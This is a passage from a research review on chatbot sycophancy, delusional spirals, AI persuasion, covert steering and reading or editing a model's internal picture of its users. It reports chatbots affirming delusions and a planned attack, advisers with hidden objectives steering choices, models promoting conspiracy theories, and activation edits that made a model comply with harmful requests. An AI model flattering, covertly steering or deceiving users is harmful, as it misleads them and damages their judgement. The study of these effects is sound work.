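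One flattering reply may do little, but in a long conversation each reply affects what the user says next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. The simulated user is perfectly rational, in that they follow Bayes' rule, and starts with no opinion on a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round the user states a view, and the more they believe a view, the more often they state it. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence and reports one, and the user updates their belief.

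Each piece of evidence points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the false view with probability 2/5. A user who believes the chatbot is impartial therefore multiplies their odds on a view by 1.5 each time it reports evidence for that view. If they start out 50% sure of the false view, one report in its favour raises that to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. Once reports for the false view outnumber those against it by twelve, they are over 99% sure of it, the level that Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

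Users almost never become sure of the false view with an impartial chatbot, because 60% of its reports point to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the view the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, users became sure of the false view significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half of users became sure of it. The chatbot followed the user's early leanings and had no goal of convincing anyone.

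Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the user voices the false view, a chatbot limited to true statements can find support for it unless both pieces of evidence point the other way. Support is therefore available with probability $1 - (3/5)^2 = 0.64$. When the user voices the true view, the chatbot has to report evidence for the false one only if both pieces favour it, which has probability $(2/5)^2 = 0.16$. If the user currently believes the false view with probability $q$, the chance that an always-sycophantic but truthful chatbot supports it is

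$$0.64q + 0.16(1-q) = 0.16 + 0.48q.$$

This exceeds one half once $q$ is above about 71%. The replies, which usually lead the user back to the truth at lower values of $q$, then usually lead further away, so a few unlucky early reports can decide where the user ends up.

Warning users also helped only in part. Chandra and colleagues gave some simulated users full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but left them to infer from the conversation how often it was sycophantic. False certainty became much rarer among these users, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. When the share was higher, users noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. A chatbot that selected true facts misled these users more often than one that made facts up, because it was harder to detect.

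The model's user learns about the question only from the chatbot, without the doctor, newspaper or sceptical friend that can protect real people. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), another mathematical model, includes outside evidence. In that model, the user can settle into either a true or a delusional belief, and strong, authentic outside evidence can move them back to the true one. Both models suggest that isolation matters a great deal, since an isolated person has fewer ways to leave the loop.

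### Delusions that involve a chatbot

Chandra and colleagues had real cases in mind. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another chatbot user, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept talking to them. By the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 reports of such cases, and reporters had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

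Dohnány and colleagues compare such cases to folie à deux, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The user expresses a belief, the chatbot adapts to it, and the user takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable companion. The strengthened belief then shapes the next reply. People with psychosis may be at particular risk because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer and have fewer people to contradict them.

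To test the mechanism, Dohnány and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play both sides of more than 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. The simulated users began with different levels of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personas, some of which encouraged paranoia. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that a chatbot can adapt to a paranoid user in an unhelpful way. Because no people took part, the study provides little evidence about how a person would respond.

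The philosopher Lucy Osler thinks the usual account, in which a chatbot makes an error and a person believes it, misses what happens in these conversations. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend across a person and their tools. In a standard example, a man with memory loss relies on a notebook so thoroughly that it functions as part of his memory. If he relied on a chatbot in the same way and it invented a museum, he could come to "remember" a favourite place that never existed.

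Osler focuses more on false beliefs that start with the user. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, his companion on the chatbot service Replika, that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai called the plan wise, told him he was well trained and said it still loved him. On Christmas Day Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. A diary could have stored his plans but not responded to them. Osler argues that a chatbot is both a tool for thinking and an apparent companion, and that the companion's approval makes a private belief feel like a shared reality. This could happen without Chail believing that Sarai was a person.

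None of this establishes that chatbots cause psychosis. Psychiatrists found that Chail was psychotic, and a person who is becoming delusional may talk to a chatbot more because of the delusion. Ketamine can itself distort a person's sense of reality. Longreads mentions the first peer-reviewed case report, about a woman with no previous psychosis whom doctors treated at the University of California, San Francisco. The report carefully documents one patient, but it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Hudon and Stip (2025) use "AI psychosis" as a descriptive label, not a diagnosis.

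Research on the question is also thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. The seventh tested chatbots on written scenarios and found that they were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the simulated user expressed indirectly. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) offer a framework for future research, suggesting that sycophancy may combine with two other tendencies, mirroring the user's language and producing highly personal content. Still, the cases establish that chatbots have sometimes affirmed delusions and dangerous plans when a friend would probably have objected.

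### Effects on certainty and judgement

Experiments with ordinary users give a less alarming picture. In the broadest, Conlon and Schwardmann gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either straight away, after a short chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

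The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected it to push people further in the direction they already leaned. Instead, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with a correct answer, people also became slightly more accurate.

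The likely reason is that a one-sided adviser can still mention something the user had not considered. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than having no chat at all. People who had talked to the ordinary chatbot also became more certain that they had chosen well, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer and 0.12 on matters of preference. The gain in accuracy justified some of that added certainty, but there is no way to check whether it was justified on matters of preference.

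These chats lasted at most four minutes, and few participants probably had strong feelings about most of the problems. Results are less reassuring when people have a stake in being right. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts, in which people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the relationship than people who talked to one that challenged them. Naveed and Fain add that the sycophantic chatbot also made people more confident they were in the right. Rathje and colleagues found that deliberately sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes on divisive political issues more extreme and more certain, but standard models had no effect.

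Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with challenge, so their result could come from challenge changing minds as much as from flattery hardening them. Naveed and Fain's results fit this possibility. People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, whichever version of the chatbot they had. But their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the uninstructed one. The overall difference between versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. If the difference is real, an agreeable chatbot may do harm mainly by failing to prompt doubts that people would otherwise have had.

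Such doubts matter when they would lead someone to test an idea. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, in a version of a classic psychology task. To succeed, a person has to look for examples that would prove their guess wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann take the results as evidence that using AI may make people more inclined to look only for confirmation.

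### Opinion shifts that flattery does not explain

Agreement may not be the only unintended influence. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some talked to a chatbot with no assigned position, and others to one told to maintain one of the two positions. Neither chatbot was told to persuade. The 616 participants included a control group who recorded their views without talking to a chatbot.

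On a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far), the chatbot with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" relative to the control group. When it was instructed to hold that position, it moved them 0.96 points. When it was instructed to hold the opposite position, people moved 0.38 points towards "too far".

The chatbot with no assigned position moved people in one direction, and had the greatest effect on those who initially disagreed with it. If it had merely agreed with everyone, it would have confirmed people on both sides in their views. Frantzi and colleagues attribute the one-way shift to a leaning that the model acquired in training. The model also argued better for the side it leaned towards, offering evidence in 98% of those conversations. When it argued the other side, it offered evidence in 88% and changed the subject more often. Good arguments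 for the other side may be scarcer, which would produce the same difference without any bias in the model.

The chatbot was sycophantic in nearly every conversation, including 98% of those where it had no assigned position. People felt that a sycophantic chatbot agreed with them more and was more persuasive. Sycophancy was not associated with how far opinions moved, but the experiment had little chance of detecting such an effect because so few conversations were free of sycophancy. The experiment still shows that a pleasant, seemingly agreeable conversation can move people away from their own view without anyone intending it. The second view should therefore be broadened, because training can harm people's judgement by giving a model opinions as well as by rewarding agreement.

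### What users and developers can do

Users can ask a chatbot to be more critical, but only if they suspect that they need criticism. The instruction to put accuracy first made the model in Naveed and Fain's test much harder to argue out of a right answer, but it helped less with personal disputes. The researchers described 1,591 conflicts to the chatbot from each side in turn. Without the instruction, the chatbot told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 25% of the conflicts. With it, that fell to 19%.

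Developers have more control. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releasing a model, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and block a release over behaviour problems even when user ratings were good. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no steady increase in sycophancy over time. Commercial pressure may still work against improvement. When OpenAI released the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained and the company promised to make it warmer, according to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*.

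Removing agreement would be a mistake, because users are often right. If a cautious saver has debts and no emergency fund, a chatbot that supports their caution is giving good advice. Agreement is a problem when it depends on who is asking, for example if the same chatbot tells each person in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. A developer can test for this by presenting the same facts from opposite sides and comparing the replies.

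That test works only when the developer knows the facts. In the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, Osler accepts that less sycophancy and more fact-checking would help, but worries that chatbots depend on users' own accounts of their lives. Someone who says their colleagues are plotting against them may be facing a real campaign or developing a delusion. A friend might know the colleagues, or notice that the person has stopped sleeping. The chatbot has only the user's description, so even one that never flattered could not tell whether to agree.

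## The case that the danger is overstated

Most users have other sources of information. They can ask a colleague, read the news or stop using the chatbot. Sceptics think that the arguments about covert steering and training for approval give too little weight to this freedom. They also doubt that results from people paid to talk to a chatbot carry over to people who use one for their own purposes. They expect an assistant that understands its users to benefit most of them.

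### Getting people to listen

A sceptic can accept that chatbots are very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems reliably beat the experts, who included world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their own issues and prepared in advance. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

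The way the AI systems won is more encouraging for sceptics. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to how much information an AI can produce quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. This advantage doesn't depend on working out what the listener privately thinks.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Experiments remove this difficulty. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, researchers assigned people to a chatbot that argued about immigration or the minimum wage, and the survey moved them on after 500 seconds. A political campaign can't assign voters to a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the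 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results and finds none. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the campaign spending on AI-generated advertisements, which came to at least $187 million, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because polls go wrong for many reasons and the spending was on advertisements, not conversations with chatbots. The Republicans might also have done worse without the advertisements.

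The difficulty of getting people's attention protects them less from an assistant they already consult. The saver who asks an assistant whether to invest is waiting for its answer. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied 233 people who asked an AI adviser about purchases and personal problems. Advisers with a hidden objective shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

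Sceptics can reply that people discount advice from a source they distrust. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. Most of the effect remained despite the warning. The chatbot was also right in this experiment, so distrust left people with less accurate beliefs.

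Without a warning, people may resist persuasion by a chatbot less than persuasion by a person. The marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human, although a language model wrote all the replies. Tomaino (2026) explains in *From People to Prompts* that people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They apparently saw little point in trying to convince a machine. The topics were minor, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people might argue harder about something that mattered to them.

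### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from an experiment that let people choose what they talked about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

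Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely views differ from person to person). A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

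Secrecy probably doesn't explain why the covert chatbot did so badly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed some people a chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions before the conversation. This made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues in the study, so hiding its purpose should, if anything, have made the covert chatbot more persuasive.

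A better explanation may lie in how often the policy came up. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. In a simple version of that idea,

$$\text{average shift} = \text{share of users reached} \times \text{average shift among those reached}.$$

The average effect that Velez and colleagues found, 0.034 standard deviations, could have come from a small share of users, from all of them, or from any share in between. If the covert arguments worked as well as the open conversation on everyone they reached, they needed to reach only $0.034 / 0.36$, or about 9%, of users to produce that average. They could also have reached everyone and moved people by an average of 0.034 standard deviations.

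The difference matters for safety. If the arguments reached everyone, people can hear a chatbot's covert case for weeks and barely change their views, which would be strong protection. If the arguments reached few people, users were safe mainly because they seldom discussed the policy, and a company could get around that by having the chatbot raise the subject. People also bring some subjects to a chatbot much more often than economic policy, and someone who asks every week about their savings or their marriage would be exposed to many more covert arguments.

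Duration also complicates the comparison, because the covert arguments had eight weeks to build up, while the open conversation happened once and part of a conversation's effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a British study, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot's effect on attitudes to immigration fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points over five weeks, leaving 57%. If the 21-point shift faded at these rates, about 8 to 12 points would remain. That is not a trivial shift after a month, and it is still far more than eight weeks of covert argument produced.

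The experiment also leaves out much of what worries people about chatbots. It covered one economic policy, where users had a view to defend and little to lose personally by changing it. The chatbot always argued against that view, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would have strengthened it, so the small effect is weak evidence about the harm from training for approval. The average change was one point, but a few people could have moved much further.

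The study's design could make covert influence on elections look either too weak or too strong. A chatbot that argues against each user's view pushes supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so its effects would partly cancel out in a vote. Someone trying to win would push everyone the same way. A consistent shift of one percentage point among 100 million voters would change a million answers, enough to decide a close contest, but the result gives no reason to expect a landslide.

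### Where ordinary influence leads

Chatbots change people's minds even when nobody has told them to persuade, and some of those changes may be improvements. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) judge such changes by comparing them with those in deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views, then give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then give their views again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

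Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and chatbot design. They recruited 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed one of the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people in them reported that their views had changed.

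For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the chats with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support when citizens deliberated also tended to gain support when people talked to a chatbot. The association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no sign of this association, so using a chatbot or answering the questions twice doesn't explain it.

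This result gives the sceptics considerable support. If a chatbot moves people in roughly the direction they would move after hearing from experts and fellow citizens, a large belief shift is not in itself a sign of harm. The six models also had similar effects on people's views, which makes it less likely that one company's product was shifting its users' views in an unusual direction. But models that share a bias would also have similar effects, and the people who prepare the briefing materials for a deliberative poll can be biased too.

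Deliberation in the polls brought people's views closer together, with the standard deviation falling by 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations about political questions, the standard deviation rose by 0.11. Deliberation also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chats left it about the same.

Deliberation and a chatbot can change the average opinion by the same amount but have different effects on how far apart people are. Suppose two people rate a proposal at 3 and 7. If deliberation moves them to 5 and 6, the average rises from 5 to 5.5 and the gap between their ratings shrinks from 4 points to 1. If a chatbot instead leaves the first person at 3 and moves the second to 8, the average also rises to 5.5, but the gap grows to 5.

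Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more sycophantic than fellow citizens with opposing views, but they did not test this. The increase in spread was also not significantly larger than in the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07). For those who worry about training for approval, the increase is a hint that chatbots leave out the part of deliberation where people must deal with someone who disagrees.

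The models had no hidden objective, so the experiment can't show how people would fare if the models did. It does give researchers a baseline for judging models that have one. Hewitt and colleagues would be especially concerned if a model's influence departed from the results of a deliberative poll in a way that benefited the company that made it. That comparison requires a recent deliberative poll on the same question, and nobody runs those on personal decisions such as whether someone should buy a particular fund.

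### False beliefs, accuracy and correction

The sceptics' case faces a harder test when someone tells a chatbot to mislead. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to a chatbot that argued either for or against it.

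In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Arguing for the truth was therefore no more persuasive on average. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by almost as much, 11.9 points, and tried to promote the theories in 97% of conversations. One participant started 49% confident that the government was spreading "chemtrails" to control behaviour and ended at 99%.

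These results support the argument about covert steering, since a chatbot that argues for a falsehood can move people a long way towards it. They also give some support to the worry about training chatbots on users' approval. When the chatbot promoted the theory in the first experiment, people rated its arguments as stronger, found it more collaborative, and came away trusting AI more, so training on their ratings would have rewarded the misleading chatbot. Costello and colleagues point out that the participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot that promoted one was affirming their judgement.

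The sceptics' best evidence comes from an experiment in which Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When asked to promote a theory, the model raised belief in it by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than in the earlier experiments, but it was still about as good at lowering belief. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting facts. Where it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction.

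A chatbot can therefore mislead people with true statements, as in the earlier calculation with ten facts about a fund. The accuracy rule may also work better for conspiracy theories than for investments. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, and a false theory has few good facts in its favour. But a risky fund may have an excellent ten-year record that an honest-sounding assistant can quote.

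Correction worked better still. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted one by one in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. The person who had become 99% sure about chemtrails finished at 10%. A false belief that a chatbot has just created is evidently easy to remove, at least when someone knows which claims were false and rebuts them straight away. In ordinary life, other sources may contradict the chatbot eventually, but users have no one to point out each false claim.

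Large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. People were also reluctant to spread what they had come to believe. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts and said how likely they would be to share them. The proportion willing to post in favour of a theory fell by about 24 percentage points after the chatbot argued against it. After the chatbot argued in favour, the proportion rose by 4 to 9 points with the three models that mostly followed the instruction, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

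Those three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, promoted the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations in which it was told to, and usually argued against it. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to mislead. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such an instruction, but in early 2026 most had not. GPT-5.2's resistance is reassuring about outsiders who want to misuse a well-guarded model, but less reassuring about a company that sets its own assistant's objective.

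Across the four experiments, frequent users of AI changed their views less than other people did, while those who trusted AI more changed theirs further. Sceptics can read the first result as a sign that people learn caution with practice, a possibility Acemoglu and colleagues left open. But the experimenters did not assign people to use AI often, and frequent users may have differed from the start.

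### The benefits of being understood

A chatbot that made no inferences about its users would be hard to work with. When someone pastes in a job application and writes "can you make this better?", the chatbot has to guess from whatever else they have written whether they want a spelling check or a complete rewrite. Without such guesses, it would also have to explain investing to a nervous saver and an economist in the same way. Restricting what a chatbot may infer would make covert steering harder, but it would also remove these benefits.

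Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, gave reasons to expect such benefits and then tested them. A model that infers the intention behind an incomplete request should misinterpret it less often. A model that infers feelings and wishes should make someone discussing a personal problem feel more understood.

The researchers applied four methods for improving theory of mind to two older models, GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. Two changed only the model's instructions, for example by asking it to take the other person's perspective. The other two trained the model on theory-of-mind problems. All four had improved the models' scores on standard story-based tests.

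In simulated conversations about mathematics, physics, coding and editing, none of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement, and one trained version of Llama did 6.6 points worse at physics. Emotional support improved, but only slightly. The best methods raised GPT-4o's overall score on one set of counselling conversations from 7.37 to 7.58. With Llama, both forms of training lowered the scores for ethical conduct, so training that makes a model better at listening can make it worse in other ways.

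Gong and colleagues then asked 100 people to discuss a problem of their choice, such as a crisis at work or academic pressure, over three rounds. In each round, people ranked replies from different versions of a model without knowing which was which. They tended to rank the versions with improved instructions slightly higher, but the differences were not statistically significant for either model. For GPT-4o, people ranked the most popular version first 29% of the time and the original first 22% of the time.

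These findings count against the large benefits that some sceptics expect from better theory of mind. They might still help the sceptics' case, since a chatbot that gains little from these methods when it tries to help people may gain just as little when it tries to steer them. The test compared each model with a slightly improved version of itself, and Gong and colleagues suggest that the originals may already have inferred enough for most tasks. It therefore can't show how much people would lose if a chatbot stopped inferring what they think altogether. And because people ranked the replies by preference, the study could have missed benefits they would notice only later, such as remembering an explanation pitched at the right level.

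## Whether chatbots infer what users think, and whether it makes them more persuasive

A chatbot might give a reply that suits a nervous saver without having inferred that the saver is nervous. The word "stupid" in the saver's message might lead directly to reassuring words, without the model forming any judgement about the person that could shape its later replies. The argument about covert steering holds only if the model forms such a judgement, acts on it, and is more persuasive because of it.

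### Reading a user's traits from inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Researchers call this list a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something about the conversation from the hidden state. To build one for education, a researcher collects conversations with users whose education is known and records the hidden state $h$ at the end of each. The researcher then finds a weight for each number in $h$ so that the weighted sum separates users who went to university from those who didn't:

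$$\hat{p}(\text{university}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and the fraction turns the sum into a probability. If the probe also works on new conversations, the hidden state contains information about education in a simple form. The formula has to be simple because a complicated one could learn to work out the answer itself.

Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat, an open model. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers also built a dashboard that let people see and change the chatbot's inferences about them. They didn't expect the readings to be perfectly reliable, and compared them to early fuel gauges in cars,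 which were erratic but still useful.

In October 2026, Garg's *How High Is 0.6* examined how much of this accuracy came from the wording of the conversations. Garg trained an ordinary text classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the conversations, without giving it access to the model's hidden states. The classifier was right 92% to 98% of the time, and every probe that read users' traits scored within the classifier's margin of error.

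Garg calls the score available from wording alone the floor and the best achievable score the ceiling. What matters is how much of the gap between them a probe closes:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Some well-known findings pass this test easily. In a study of whether models represent the truth of a statement, probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations. A text classifier trained on the same comparisons was 49% accurate, which is about chance. With a ceiling of 100%, $U$ is $(0.97 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49)$, or 0.94. But if a text classifier can predict a user's age from wording alone with 96% accuracy, a probe can improve on it by at most four percentage points.

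The problem arose because the conversations were role-plays written to reveal the user's traits. If a simulated pensioner keeps mentioning their pension, a program that counts words can guess their age, whether or not the model has inferred it too. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy cannot show whether a user model exists.

### Changing the model's picture of the user

A more telling test is to change the model's supposed picture of the user and see whether its answers change too. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this. The "belief" in the title is the model's judgement about the user, not something the user believes. The study used three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B), with about 27,000 real chatbot conversations and 31,000 prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

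The researchers first have the model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's intent is good-faith or abusive, and record the probability it gives to each option. Models can favour an option because of its position in the list, so the researchers rotate the options, vary the wording and average the results. The average, $b_a(c)$, is the model's judgement about trait $a$ in conversation $c$. The researchers don't check this judgement against the real user, because they are measuring what the model infers, whether or not it is correct.

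Next, they run the model on the conversation without any questions, take its hidden state $h$ at the end, and compress it with a matrix $A$:

$$v = A h.$$

The hidden state has 4,096 numbers and $v$ has 128. A second copy of the model then receives a question about the user but never sees the conversation. The researchers use another matrix, $B$, to expand the 128 numbers, and add the result to the second copy's own hidden state $h'$:

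$$h' \rightarrow h' + B v.$$

They adjust $A$ and $B$, leaving the model itself unchanged, to make the second copy's answers $\hat{b}_a(c)$ as close as possible to the first copy's. To do this, they minimise the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_a(c) \,\|\, \hat{b}_a(c))$, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Anything the second copy gets right about this particular user must have come through the 128 numbers.

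Probes could read the model's judgements of the user from these 128 numbers almost as well as from the full hidden state. Garg's objection could apply here too, since the wording of a conversation might also predict those judgements. But it doesn't explain what happened when the researchers changed the numbers.

To turn a judgement of "male" into "female", the researchers subtracted the average vector for users the model judged to be male from the average for those it judged to be female. They added the difference to the model's activity and asked the questions again, which flipped 78% of Llama's judgements about the user. Ordinary steering, which does the same with the full hidden state, flipped 21%, and a random vector of the same size flipped 13%. The researchers tried several strengths for each method and reported the most successful, so these are best cases. The new method beat ordinary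 steering by 23 percentage points on OLMo and 13 on Qwen.

When the researchers edited one trait in Llama's model of the user, its judgements about the other twelve flipped 37% of the time on average. The traits are therefore not represented separately, and an edit meant to make a user seem poorer might also change how educated they seem. In all three models, four changes were nearly identical: from hostile to conversational, from sceptical of AI to trusting, from intolerant to tolerant of its errors, and from malicious to well-meaning. These models may therefore treat a user who distrusts AI somewhat like one who means harm. Malicious prompts made up over half of the data, which may have strengthened this association.

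Changing the model's internal picture of the user also changed its ordinary replies. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income from middle to low led the model to recommend cheaper travel. Changing the picture so that the user seemed well-meaning also made Llama less likely to refuse the same harmful requests. This is good evidence that small models hold a picture of the user that affects their answers. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it on the closed models behind the most popular chatbots.

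Holmov and colleagues found another reason to distrust role-played conversations. As earlier studies had done, they trained probes on messages in which users announced a trait. The probe for Llama scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but 0.43 on judgements that the model had formed in natural conversations. A probe trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both.

### From traits to beliefs

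The 13 traits include the user's emotional state, their trust in AI, and whether they are looking for the truth or for confirmation. None of them is an opinion about a subject. A model could infer that the saver is stressed without inferring whether they think the stock market is gambling, or think that investing is sensible for other people but not for them. These two opinions call for different arguments, so inferring a trait gives a persuader less useful information than inferring a belief.

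The closest evidence from inside models concerns what users want rather than what they think. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) examined eight models in conversations where a user needs help with a task. Just before a model acted, probes could read which kinds of request were active, but the exact details were much easier to read at the point where the user had stated them. When a user changed a detail, the old version kept influencing what the model did, alongside the new one. A chatbot that treated opinions this way might keep arguing with a view the user had given up. But these users had stated their wishes outright, so the models didn't have to infer them.

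*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models can infer beliefs. It uses generated conversations in which simulated agents change their minds at points chosen in advance, so questions such as what an agent believed before the fifth turn have known answers. The questions are about these agents, though, not the person the model is talking to.

A direct test would record people's opinions before a conversation in which they never state them. Researchers would then check whether the model's hidden state predicts those opinions better than the wording of their messages does, and whether editing the model's estimate of them changes the arguments it chooses. None of these studies does this. The behavioural evidence also gives little support for such inference, at least for o3, which did no better than chance when Moore and colleagues had it discover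 a program's beliefs and values for itself.

Developers may be able to train chatbots to infer what users think. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulate users, each with a written record of beliefs, goals and moods that changes after every turn. One model uses the record to write the user's messages, and another, called the Oracle, uses it to write the replies. A third model then trains on the Oracle's replies with only the conversation as input, so it has to learn to respond to things the user hasn't said.

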